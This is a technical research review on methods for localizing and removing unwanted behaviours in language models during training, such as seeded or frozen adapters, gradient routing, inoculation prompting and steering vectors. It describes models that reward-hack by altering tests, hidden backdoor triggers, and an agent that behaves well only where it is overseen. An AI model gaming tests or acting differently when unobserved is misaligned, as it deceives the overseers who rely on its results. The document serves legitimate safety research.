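A few months later, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, ran a control of this kind for a method that uses labels. They trained Qwen3-8B on puzzles in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target and can cheat by altering the tests. In the control, two adapters without contrasting seeds both learned from every attempt, and the researchers then removed one. The remaining model cheated about 22 per cent of the time, while models trained normally on the same puzzles cheated most of the time.

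The match with 22 per cent in the sign-reversed run is a coincidence, since the models and tasks differ. The full method also gives the retained adapter separate practice in an environment without the loophole, which probably lowered the rate in the control too. Still, removing one of two similar adapters left about as much hacking as wassname found with either seed, and puzzle solving was no worse than in the version that used labels.

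Removing half of the trained parameters doesn't always work so well. Ward and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained hacks. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it hacked on about 80 per cent of tasks with one of its two adapters removed, compared with about 30 per cent for the original model. Without that prompt, it hacked on less than about 5 per cent of tasks, but so did models trained with nearly all the other methods. The size of the effect depends on the setting, so seeding needs its own control with the same model, task and training.

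A rough calculation shows how a large drop in hacking could occur without any localization. Changes to a model's internal scores add up more naturally in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), than in percentages. Suppose hacking rises from 6.6 to 52.9 per cent during training, so the log-odds rise from −2.65 to 0.12. If each half of the adapter contributed half of that rise, removing either one would bring the log-odds back to −1.27, or 22 per cent hacking. If hacking began at 1 per cent instead, removing either half would leave about 10 per cent.

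Real models won't follow this arithmetic exactly, because a hack takes many tokens and the effects of the two halves need not be additive. But two halves that learned the same amount could still produce a drop in hacking of 63 per cent or more, so the drop does not mean that 63 per cent of the learning was in the dedicated half.

### A short run with a warm start

The seeded runs lasted 30 steps of 32 attempts each, or 960 attempts in total, and the runs that kept the whole adapter lasted 40 steps. In the original benchmark, hacking took off only after more than 20,000 attempts, so the seeded runs probably began from a model that had already started to hack.

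wassname describes a shortcut of this kind, which is to save the model when its first hack appears and continue from there with a new adapter. The description of one saved model, *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)*, gives the details. After ten warm-up steps, which included demonstrations from a teacher, the model solved about 9 per cent of test problems and hacked on almost none. About 6.6 per cent of its training attempts were hacks. wassname then merged the warm-up adapter into the original weights.

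Anything the model learned during such a warm-up is in the retained part, which ablation does not remove. There may have been little to remove, since hacking on test problems was still close to zero. But hacking can increase quickly from that point, and a version saved ten steps later hacked on about 84 per cent of test problems. The description of that later version, *vgrout-bootstrap-leetcode-s43*, gives a hacking rate of only 9 per cent during training, so rates at this stage evidently depend a great deal on how and when researchers measure them.

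The warm start also gives a rough measure of useful learning. If the seeded run began from the ten-step model, the share of problems solved rose from about 9 per cent at the start to 17.2 per cent after training and ablation, so the retained half would have learned some programming. But with 128 answers per model, this gain is only about two standard errors, and a fair comparison would need an unseeded model trained for just as long.

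Sampling more answers would not remove the uncertainty that comes from training, because reinforcement learning can end very differently with another random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong and colleagues repeated each intervention with three random seeds and sampled ten answers to each of 113 test problems. Most runs either prevented hacking completely or ended with a hacking rate of 40 to 60 per cent, and sometimes both outcomes occurred under the same intervention. They warned that a single run would often have led them to the wrong conclusion. wassname gives no range across repeated runs and says that limited computing power prevented larger or more experiments.

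No one seems to have replicated the result. Ward and colleagues cite the experiment as concurrent work but did not test seeding. The evidence therefore comes from one small model, one loophole and very short training.

### Can the direction recognize hacks?

Before trying initialization alone, wassname used the behaviour direction to sort the model's attempts for gradient routing. Attempts that looked like hacks would update only the dedicated half, so the direction would replace human or automatic labels. At first this worked remarkably well:

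| Direction used for sorting | Hacking after training and ablation |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 32.3% |
| Hack versus honest solution | 0% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0% |
| Random | 9.4% |

The vampire direction was a placebo, computed from texts that had nothing to do with programming, so it should not have worked. Its success exposed a flaw in the setup. To shorten a run from more than 40 hours to five, wassname had added four ready-made hacks from a teacher to each batch for the first 30 steps, but had added no honest solutions. The added hacks therefore differed from the model's own attempts in style and origin as well as in honesty, and almost any meaningful direction could pick them out.

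The random direction did a little worse, at 9.4 per cent, but that is only 3 answers out of 32, which isn't reliably different from none. Unlike the other two directions, it also lay outside the space in which the adapter operated, so it was a less demanding test than an unrelated but meaningful direction.

For a more realistic test, wassname collected hacks and honest attempts that the model had written itself and checked how well different directions separated them. The measure was the F₀.₅ score:

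F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged attempts that are hacks, and recall is the share of hacks that are flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1. The formula gives more weight to precision, so a classifier with precision 0.9 and recall 0.3 scores 0.64, while one with the two values reversed scores 0.35.

wassname computed the directions from hand-written pairs, from pairs that the model wrote, from the vampire texts and, for comparison, from the true labels of real attempts:

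| Source of the direction | Activations between layers | Weight gradients | Inside the adapter (Ax) | Adapter output (BAx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Model-written pairs | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

No direction computed without true labels reached 0.5. For gradients, the vampire direction scored almost as well as the model-written pairs and much better than the hand-written ones. Even directions computed with true labels scored at most 0.69, so a single direction may not be enough to describe hacking in this model. At the adapter's output, the model-written pairs unexpectedly scored higher than the true labels, which suggests that the scores are noisy. Routing by direction also failed in full training runs in the realistic setting.

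The low scores aren't directly comparable with the 97 per cent that Wu and Tang reported for their shortcut direction. Wu and Tang measured the chance that a random hack scores higher than a random honest attempt, which doesn't depend on how common hacks are. The F₀.₅ score depends partly on precision, which falls as hacks become rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of hacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other attempts. If half of 1,000 attempts are hacks, its F₀.₅ score is 0.94. If only 70 are hacks, it flags 63 of them along with about 47 other attempts, and the score falls to 0.62. Hacks are rare early in training, when a routing method most needs to act.

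Labels can also produce a much better classifier. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong and colleagues trained a probe on labelled hacks from models that had already learned to cheat. The probe scored 99 per cent on Wu and Tang's measure before training began. Its accuracy during one set of training runs was only 80 per cent, so a probe that scores well on saved examples may do worse as the model changes.

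It isn't clear how precise a direction must be for routing. Earlier studies of gradient routing left out some labels but did not test false alarms, so wassname inferred that routing needs high precision. Seeding may tolerate a worse direction, because it doesn't have to classify individual attempts and only needs to make the dedicated half learn hacking faster on average. But if the direction overlaps only slightly with what the model learns when it hacks, the head start will be small.

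The vampire direction would have been just as useful in the initialization experiment, but wassname did not try it there. If ablating a module seeded with vampires and werewolves had removed as much hacking, the behaviour in the seed could not have explained the result.

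## What if the module already has the behaviour and is frozen?

The seeded module in wassname's experiment started with a slight tendency to hack and had to learn the rest. Developers can instead start with a module that already has the full behaviour and freeze it during the main training. Researchers have tested this on many more models and behaviours than they have seeding, and it often keeps most of the unwanted behaviour out of the retained part. It usually also prevents some useful learning, and a frozen module can supply only what it learned beforehand.

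### How much must the module supply?

All the trainable parts of a network learn from the same output error, so they have little reason to learn what a frozen module already contributes. Suppose the training data call for an output of 1 and the frozen module always contributes m. The retained part then learns until its own output is

p = 1 − m

If m is 0.95, only 0.05 of the behaviour remains once developers remove the module.

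Freezing suits only a module that already has nearly all of the behaviour. In the earlier two-layer example, the seeded pathway grew from 0.125 to 0.82 during training and left 18 per cent of the behaviour to the other pathway. If it had been frozen at 0.125, it would have left 87.5 per cent.

A module can also supply too much of the behaviour. If m is 1.2, the retained part learns to contribute −0.2 to cancel the excess. Removing the module then leaves a model that has learned to suppress the behaviour.

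Freezing clearly helps preserve useful skills. Unlike a trainable module, a frozen one can't absorb any programming skill, so developers lose none of it when they remove the module.

### Bias-only models, security vectors and honeypots

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a frozen model to keep another model from learning shortcuts. In one set of questions about pictures, "tennis" was the most common answer to questions beginning "What sport", so a model could often answer correctly without using the picture. Clark and colleagues first trained a "bias-only" model that was given only the type of question. They then froze it and trained the main model alongside it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

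If the bias-only model gives "tennis" a probability of 80 per cent and the main model assigns equal probability to every answer, the combined probability of "tennis" is also 80 per cent. Teaching the main model the same shortcut would therefore reduce the training loss only slightly.

The main model sometimes overcorrected. In an artificial test with three possible answers, an extra cue showed when the bias-only model was likely to be wrong, and the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's guess in those cases. On its own, the main model then assigned that guess an average probability of only 22.5 per cent, when a third would have been right. Clark and colleagues fixed this with a gate, a learned number that set how much the bias-only model counted for each example. But training could also set the gate to zero, which let the main model learn the shortcut, so they added a penalty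 to discourage this. On picture questions where the shortcut no longer worked, a main model trained with both the gate and the penalty scored 12 percentage points higher on its own than a normally trained model. They chose the strength of the penalty using those same test questions, so the gain may be somewhat inflated.

In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained a LoRA adapter, which they called a security vector, on 100 harmful answers and froze it. With the adapter attached, they trained the model's original weights on 1,000 other harmful examples, then removed the adapter. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 0 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 55 per cent after ordinary training. In another run, the training data also included facts about 100 invented people,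 and the protected model learned all of them.

This is encouraging because the original weights were free to learn. In the linear calculation for seeding, even a perfect seed accounts for only half of the learning in its layer when the original weights train alongside it. A fully trained adapter leaves little error to learn from, so the original weights learn less.

However, a frozen module's effect can still change, because its output depends on the activations it receives, and these change as the other weights train. To keep the adapter working as the model changed, Zhou and colleagues alternated between training the adapter and moving the model's own weights towards the harmful data. The adapter still gave weaker protection when the main training used five times the learning rate used to make it. A new adapter made at the higher rate restored the protection.

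A honeypot module, unlike a frozen one, keeps learning. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) designed one to catch backdoors, which an attacker creates by planting training examples that teach a model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. Their honeypot was a small classifier attached to the first layer of a language model, where trigger words are easy to detect but sentence meaning is not. It trained alone for one pass through the data and then alongside the main classifier. An example counted for little in the main classifier's training if the honeypot fit it much better than the main classifier did.

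On film reviews, the honeypot cut the success rate of trigger-word attacks from 100 to 6.6 per cent, and that of attacks triggered by sentence structure to 22.9 per cent. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by only about one point. Developers didn't need to know the trigger in advance, whereas they would need to know it to build a frozen module for it. But the honeypot worked because of its position in the network and the reweighting of examples, so the result is little evidence about the effect of starting weights.

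### Supplying the behaviour with a prompt

A prompt can play the same role as a frozen module. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out when testing the model. The trained model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model learned Spanish without the capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

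In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this with reward hacking. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a base model that had not learned to follow instructions, on programs that just returned the expected answer to a visible test. Adding a request for such programs to the training prompts made the model hack less afterwards and solve more problems correctly.

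In most of the settings tested, prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also gave better protection against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. An exception was the hacking experiment with Qwen-2-7B, where none of the prompts made the model hack before training, yet they still reduced hacking afterwards. The prompts must therefore do something besides supplying the behaviour.

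The model may still learn the behaviour but tie it to the prompt. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this with a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They pair these with varied ordinary prompts and use the inoculation prompt for everything else. They repeated the clean examples, which made up 5 per cent of the data, until these filled a quarter of the training run. Across six combinations of model and traits, this gave less unwanted behaviour and more of the wanted trait than standard inoculation prompting. The method needs reliable labels for the small set, because unwanted behaviour increased substantially when bad examples slipped into it.

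### Supplying the behaviour with a vector

Preventative steering uses a single fixed vector. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Persona Vectors*, their name for behaviour directions that represent character traits. During training, the method changes the activations h at one layer to

h + εv

where v is the persona vector and ε is the dose. Developers remove the vector after training.

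Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained on deliberately malicious advice. A second language model scored the trained model's answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Dose during training | Evil score after removing the vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

With a random vector of the same length as the persona vector at dose 2, the score was still 98 per cent of its undefended level, so the persona vector's protection came from its direction.

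To measure how much the defences also suppress harmless learning, Grant and colleagues rewrote the training answers in capital letters, a habit the model should still learn. The trained model wrote 99.4 per cent of its letters as capitals without any defence, 50.8 per cent with steering at dose 2, and 54.8 per cent with inoculation prompts. Stronger versions of both methods protected almost completely against evil but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

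If a vector or prompt only supplied the behaviour in the data, attaching it should lower the training loss. Inoculation prompts lowered it from 3.70 to 3.36. The vector lowered it only at small doses. At dose 2, the vector raised the loss to 3.97, about as much as a random vector did, but still protected the model.

A frozen module can supply too much of a behaviour. At high doses, the vector adds more of the trait than the data call for, so training pushes the model's own weights the other way. Once the vector was removed after training, the model's activations pointed less towards evil than they had at the start. Steering also reduced the trait in a model that had learned to be evil before the defended training began. Compared with further undefended training on the same data, steering lowered its evil score by 61.0 points, while inoculation prompts lowered it by 0.7.

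The opposing push doesn't explain all of the protection from steering. When Grant and colleagues removed the part of the gradient along the persona vector, steering still gave some protection. Steering also failed for some traits. At dose 3, it lowered Qwen3-4B's score for making things up only from 99.2 to 98.5, and it had only a modest effect on that trait in Qwen2.5-7B. A single vector may be too simple to supply every behaviour.

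### Inoculation adapters

An adapter can hold more than one direction. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, train one in advance and use it as follows:

1. They train a LoRA adapter, the inoculation adapter, on examples that show only the unwanted behaviour.
2. They freeze it and add a new task adapter. They train the task adapter on data that show both wanted and unwanted behaviour.
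3. They discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the task adapter.

For example, Riché and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on 50,000 answers in enciphered French. The cipher moves the first letter of each word seven places forward in the alphabet, the second letter eight places, and so on, so "chat" (French for "cat") becomes "jpjd". They wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher, which it couldn't do on request.

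With ordinary training, the model learned the cipher slowly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of its decoded French was close to 0 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000.

The inoculation adapter learned the cipher from about 48,000 enciphered answers from another dataset, none of which contained French. The task adapter then mostly had to learn that the underlying text should be in French. After the inoculation adapter was removed, the model could answer in plain French and didn't reliably use the cipher, although this training had never shown it an unenciphered French word. Inoculation prompting didn't prevent the model from learning the cipher, because no instruction could make it use the cipher before training.

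#### Adding gates

The plain method applies the inoculation adapter at full strength to every token. A gated version learns how much of it to use. For an activation x, the gate and the adapter's output are

g = σ(Wx + b)

output = B(g ⊙ Ax)

where W and b are the gate's own trainable weights, σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If Ax is (4, 2) and g is (0.9, 0.1), then B receives (3.6, 0.2). The inoculation adapter's own weights, A and B, stay frozen. The gates start half open and have a learning rate 30 times that of the task adapter, so that they can adjust first.

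The complementary-gated version also multiplies the task adapter's Ax by 1 − g. In the example, this would multiply the first entry by 0.1 and the second by 0.9. The task adapter therefore contributes and learns less wherever the inoculation adapter is more active. This version has a separate gate for each weight matrix that the adapters modify, whereas the simpler gated version shares one gate across a layer.

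#### Nine tests

Riché and colleagues tested all three versions in nine setups with models from five families. Four of the setups involve emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of harmful advice starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
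| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Using the cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B (base model) | Capital letters | Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) |

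They compared the adapters with inoculation prompting, preventative steering and two methods that don't supply the unwanted trait, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) and KL regularization. CAFT removes directions linked to the trait from the activations during training. If the first activation represented the trait, CAFT would turn (4, 0, 5) into (0, 0, 5), so neither the model's calculation nor its gradients could use that direction. KL regularization penalizes differences between the model's responses to neutral questions and those of the original model. The penalty doesn't depend on which trait is unwanted, so it can hold back useful changes as well.

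On average, the three adapter methods were better than any of the other four at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one. KL regularization did worst, and CAFT also trailed. But results varied a lot between setups, and the confidence intervals for the averages were too wide to show how large the advantage was. The intervals for individual setups covered only variation between sampled answers, not between training runs.

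The comparison favoured the other methods in one respect. In the four misalignment setups, Riché and colleagues reported the best of three prompts and the best of three steering vectors, and in every setup they chose the best of three penalty strengths for KL regularization. They trained only one inoculation adapter per setup, using the first recipe they tried.

The adapters had the clearest advantage in the last three setups in the table, where a prompt couldn't reliably bring out the unwanted trait. All three versions of the adapter did well there, while preventative steering worked in two of the three setups and inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. With Gemma, only the adapters reduced sycophancy, and only partly. The base model in that setup had not yet learned to follow instructions, so the inoculation adapter would have learned this along with sycophancy. To prevent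 this, a temporary adapter supplied instruction-following while the inoculation adapter trained.

The nine setups also included the kind of controls that the seeding experiment lacked. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size as the proper adapter's did no better than ordinary training. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait somewhat, but it suppressed the unwanted one less than the proper adapter did. So what the adapter had learned mattered, although attaching any trained adapter may have had some effect.

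All the wanted traits were styles or habits that the models could probably already produce, so these tests don't show whether a model can learn a difficult new skill next to a frozen module. The invented facts in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were new to the model, but memorizing 100 profiles is much easier than learning to program better.

### Hidden triggers and lost traits

Inoculation prompting can leave what Riché and colleagues call surprising backdoors, which are prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour without asking for it. For example, after a model is inoculated with a prompt to give dangerous sports advice, a prompt telling it *not* to give such advice might bring the behaviour back.

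They searched three setups for these triggers, using prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Inoculation prompting left many strong triggers. The adapter methods left fewer and weaker ones, but the versions that kept more of the wanted trait also left more triggers:

| Inoculation adapter | Wanted trait kept | Unwanted trait suppressed | Surprising backdoors |
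|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Less than with prompting or steering | Most strongly of the three | None found |
| Gated | About as much as with steering | More than with steering | Some weak ones in one setup |
| Complementary-gated | About as much as with ordinary training | About as much as with steering | Clearly visible ones in two setups |

Discarding the inoculation adapter helps because no user prompt can then switch it on, whereas a user can always type something similar to an inoculation prompt. The gates may weaken this protection by partly switching off that adapter during training, which would leave more of the behaviour for the task adapter to learn.

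An automated search was also used to find prompts that provoke harmful answers in conversations with several of the trained models. The worst prompts it found didn't make models trained with plain or gated adapters significantly more harmful than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence, since another search might find other triggers. Directly asking for the unwanted behaviour could still produce it after training with any of the adapter methods and, to a lesser extent, even after training on safe data.

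### Frozen or trainable?

Training can't overwrite a frozen module, though it might overwrite a seed. But a frozen module also can't learn new forms of the behaviour. Suppose a frozen adapter has learned to replace run_tests(), and the model then learns to read the expected answers from a file. All of the new learning goes into the retained part, because nothing else can change. A trainable module could learn at least some of it.

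A frozen module may cover more than its training examples. Riché and colleagues found that adapters trained on data from a different source worked about as well as those trained on the main task's questions. Coverage of a different trait is less certain. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the evil vector at dose 5 lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but the sycophancy vector at the same dose lowered evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. An adapter trained on many kinds of cheating might therefore cover some new hacks, but developers couldn't assume it would cover all of them.

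Developers could also train the module fully and then leave it trainable. In the two-layer example, a module that started at 0.95 next to a pathway at 0.027 would finish at 0.97, with 3 per cent leakage compared with 5 per cent for a frozen module. A trainable module could learn new hacks but might also absorb useful skills. The honeypot, which trains alone first and then keeps learning, comes closest to this design.

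A frozen module also needs more preparation than a seed. wassname computed a seed from about 20 pairs of answers, while Zhou and colleagues trained a security vector on 100 examples and most of the inoculation adapters used about 5,000. Developers would need to collect examples of hacks before the main training began, when the model might not yet be able to produce them.

The experiments with frozen adapters all used fixed example answers, but in reinforcement learning (RL) the model learns from its own attempts. With a hacking adapter attached, it might cheat on nearly every problem from the first step and get little practice at solving them. Riché and colleagues note that inoculation prompts can cause a similar problem in RL by making the model explore unwanted strategies. They describe a variant in which the model writes its attempts under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains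 on them under one that encourages it. Developers could try the same with an adapter, detaching it while the model writes its attempts and attaching it for the weight update.

Inoculation prompting has had some success in RL. According to Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that it reduced the broader misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent in production training, although the models still learned to hack.

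## How do labels force a behaviour into a chosen place?

Gradient routing uses labels to favour the dedicated module at every step of training, not just at the start. It works even when the module starts with random weights.

In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing such a module leaves a model much like one never trained on the labelled data. Unlabelled examples of the same kind also tend to change the module more than the retained part. Seeding relies on this effect, called absorption, but the experiments that show it all used labels to start it.

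### Masking gradients

Alex Cloud, Turner and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024. Developers first decide which region of the network should learn from each kind of data. Each training step then works like this:

1. The program runs a batch of examples through the whole network and computes the loss as usual.
2. It works backwards through the network to find the gradients. At chosen connections, it multiplies the gradient by a mask value that depends on the example's label. A value of 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it.
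3. It updates the weights with the masked gradients.

In ordinary training, the gradient at any point v in the network is a sum over all the points u that use v's output. Gradient routing adds one factor, α, to each term:

gradient at v = sum of α × (gradient at u) × (effect of v on u)

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Suppose a layer's activations are (4, 2), the gradients there are (0.5, 0.3) and the mask is (1, 0). The next layer still receives (4, 2), so the prediction stays the same. The weights before the layer receive the gradients (0.5, 0), so the second activation contributes nothing to their update.

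### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud, Turner and colleagues used this to remove knowledge about forests from a 28-million-parameter language model. Their training data were simple children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add randomly initialized neurons to some of the layers.
2. **Route.** Train the whole network from scratch. On selected words in the forest stories, lower the learning rate for the original neurons, if necessary below zero, so that most of the learning goes into the new ones.
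3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then briefly train on other stories to repair the damage.

A negative learning rate makes the original neurons worse at predicting those words, so this method can suppress knowledge as well as move it.

When all the forest stories had labels, filtering them out of the training data was the most reliable way to keep the knowledge out of the model. When some labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate removed more of that knowledge than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

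The damage was greater in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Cloud, Turner and colleagues picked 20 words and word fragments related to virology and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on biology text by 1.69 and on ordinary educational text by 1.94, so at first the model lost more general ability than biology. After 32 training steps on ordinary text and a short attempt to restore the biology, the increases were 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on educational text. The deleted neurons had therefore held some knowledge specific to biology, but the rest of the model had also come to depend on them.

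### An agent with few labels

The same work includes a reinforcement learning experiment, which is closer to the problem of reward hacking. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares, two of which end the episode. One holds a diamond, which the agent should reach, and the other holds a ghost, which it should avoid. The training program can distinguish the diamond from the ghost only if the square the agent reaches is under oversight. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only there.

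In ordinary training, the agent received a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other final square. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek out nearby ones elsewhere.

To apply gradient routing, Cloud, Turner and colleagues gave the agent a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate that mixed their outputs. When an episode ended under oversight, only one of the experts learned from it, and the gate learned to select that expert. All other episodes updated both experts and the gate. After training, they used only the diamond expert.

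This agent did reasonably well with oversight of only 1 per cent of squares. With 5 per cent, it matched the other methods with 30 per cent. Training only on the labelled episodes failed no matter how long it continued. The small number of episodes doesn't explain this failure, because a version that could see how every episode ended eventually succeeded with a similarly small number.

This is good evidence that a few labels can separate two behaviours in reinforcement learning. However, the labels also trained the gate. The two behaviours, walking to a diamond and walking to a ghost, are equally simple and don't depend on each other, whereas a coding model's hacks and honest solutions have far more in common.

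### Masking weights instead of activations

The original version masks the gradients of activations. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved on it with selective gradient masking, which masks the gradients of the weights instead.

The difference is visible in a single neuron of the retained part. Suppose its input is 1, its input weight is 2 and its output weight is 3, so its activation is 2 and it adds 6 to the output. If the gradient at the output is 1, the other gradients are:

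| Gradient for | No mask | Activation gradient masked | Weight gradients masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Input weight | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Input from earlier layers | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Masking the activation's gradient leaves the output weight able to learn from the unwanted example, so some of the behaviour leaks into the retained part. It also blocks the gradient that would have passed through this neuron to earlier layers, even to neurons that belong to the module and are supposed to learn. Masking the weights' gradients avoids both problems.

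The full method treats three groups of data differently:

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Module learns | Retained part learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Normal | Zero the retained part's gradients | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled as harmless | Set the module to zero | Normal | No | Yes |

Switching off the module for some harmless examples trains the retained part of the network to work without it. After training, developers permanently set the module's weights to zero.

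Shilov and colleagues first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. Their 64-million-parameter model had a module made up of just one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Selective gradient masking removed more Spanish and preserved more English than the original version at every share of missing labels they tried. It also removed more Spanish than filtering whenever any labels were missing, but filtering preserved English better.

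### What does removal cost?

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They labelled whole articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier, so an article about medicine could contain a lot of unlabelled biology.

They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. To make the losses easier to interpret, they worked out how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach each one:

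| Method | Penalty on subjects close to biology | Penalty on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% |
| Selective gradient masking | 38% | 5% |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% |

A negative penalty means a filtered model did better than an ordinary one, because it spent the saved training steps on other subjects. On biology, the penalty was 99 per cent with masking and about 95 per cent with either filter. Masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects, in exchange for about 5 per cent of the training computation.

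But the model was bad at biology even before ablation. Its biology penalty was already 85 per cent, meaning it had learned only as much biology as an ordinary model would with 15 per cent of the computation. The low score after ablation is therefore partly due to poor learning. A small module that has to learn a subject almost alone may fail to learn it.

Shilov and colleagues got a more useful result with a module four times as large and looser masks, which let biology articles update the word embeddings and the MLPs' output weights. Before ablation, this model performed as well on biology as an ordinary one trained with 70 per cent of the computation. After ablation, it matched one trained with 12 per cent. This drop is better evidence of localization, although the filters removed more.

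### One module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the idea to several removable subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each subject to every MLP layer. A virology text runs through both the virology module and the ordinary network, called the core. The module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it only some of the time. General text runs through the core and sometimes also through a randomly chosen module, so that the core works with or without modules.

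The share of specialist batches that update the core is an adjustable setting, and it controls how much stays behind after ablation. Roland and colleagues measured this with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training at which an ordinary model reached the same loss. They varied the setting in a small model trained on stories about different topics:

| Topic batches that update the core | General stories | Topics with their module kept | Topics with their module removed |
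|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

The model learns more when the core can learn from everything, but it also keeps more of what the developers wanted to remove. Even with complete masking, the ratio for removed topics doesn't approach zero, because the model learns a lot about any kind of story from general ones. A filtered model has the same limit. In the main comparison on these stories, removed topics scored 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering.

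A larger experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject made up 0.25% of the training text. GRAM performed about as well as models trained separately on filtered text, both on general text and on the subjects kept and removed. GRAM needed one training run to cover five combinations of subjects, which would take five runs with filtering.

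Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The gap between kept and removed subjects, measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size, grew as the models got larger. Roland and colleagues note in a summary that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's score on the subject it kept was unexpectedly high at 5 billion.

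With complete labels, training a core on general text, freezing it and then adding an adapter for each subject worked about as well as masking. In a 100-million-parameter model, GRAM gave similar results with adapters and with extra neurons, so a seeded adapter probably isn't at a disadvantage just because it is an adapter.

Adam updates a weight using its past gradients as well as the current one, so setting the current gradient to zero doesn't keep the weight still. GRAM therefore gives each module its own optimizer and runs that optimizer only when the module is supposed to learn. A developer who combined seeding with masks would need to do the same.

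### Absorption

Labels are most useful if they also affect where the network stores what it learns from unlabelled examples. Cloud, Turner and colleagues saw signs of this when they routed a single word, "California", to one activation in a 303-million-parameter language model. After training, the words most strongly associated with that activation included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though no mask was applied to those words.

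They proposed that absorption happens in three steps:

1. Routing some labelled examples to a module creates features there that are useful for a wider range of examples.
2. The module also runs on unlabelled examples of the same kind, and its features reduce the error on them.
3. Because little error remains, the rest of the network doesn't learn those features.

The last two steps are gradient starvation, and neither needs labels. Seeding would replace the first step with a choice of starting weights.

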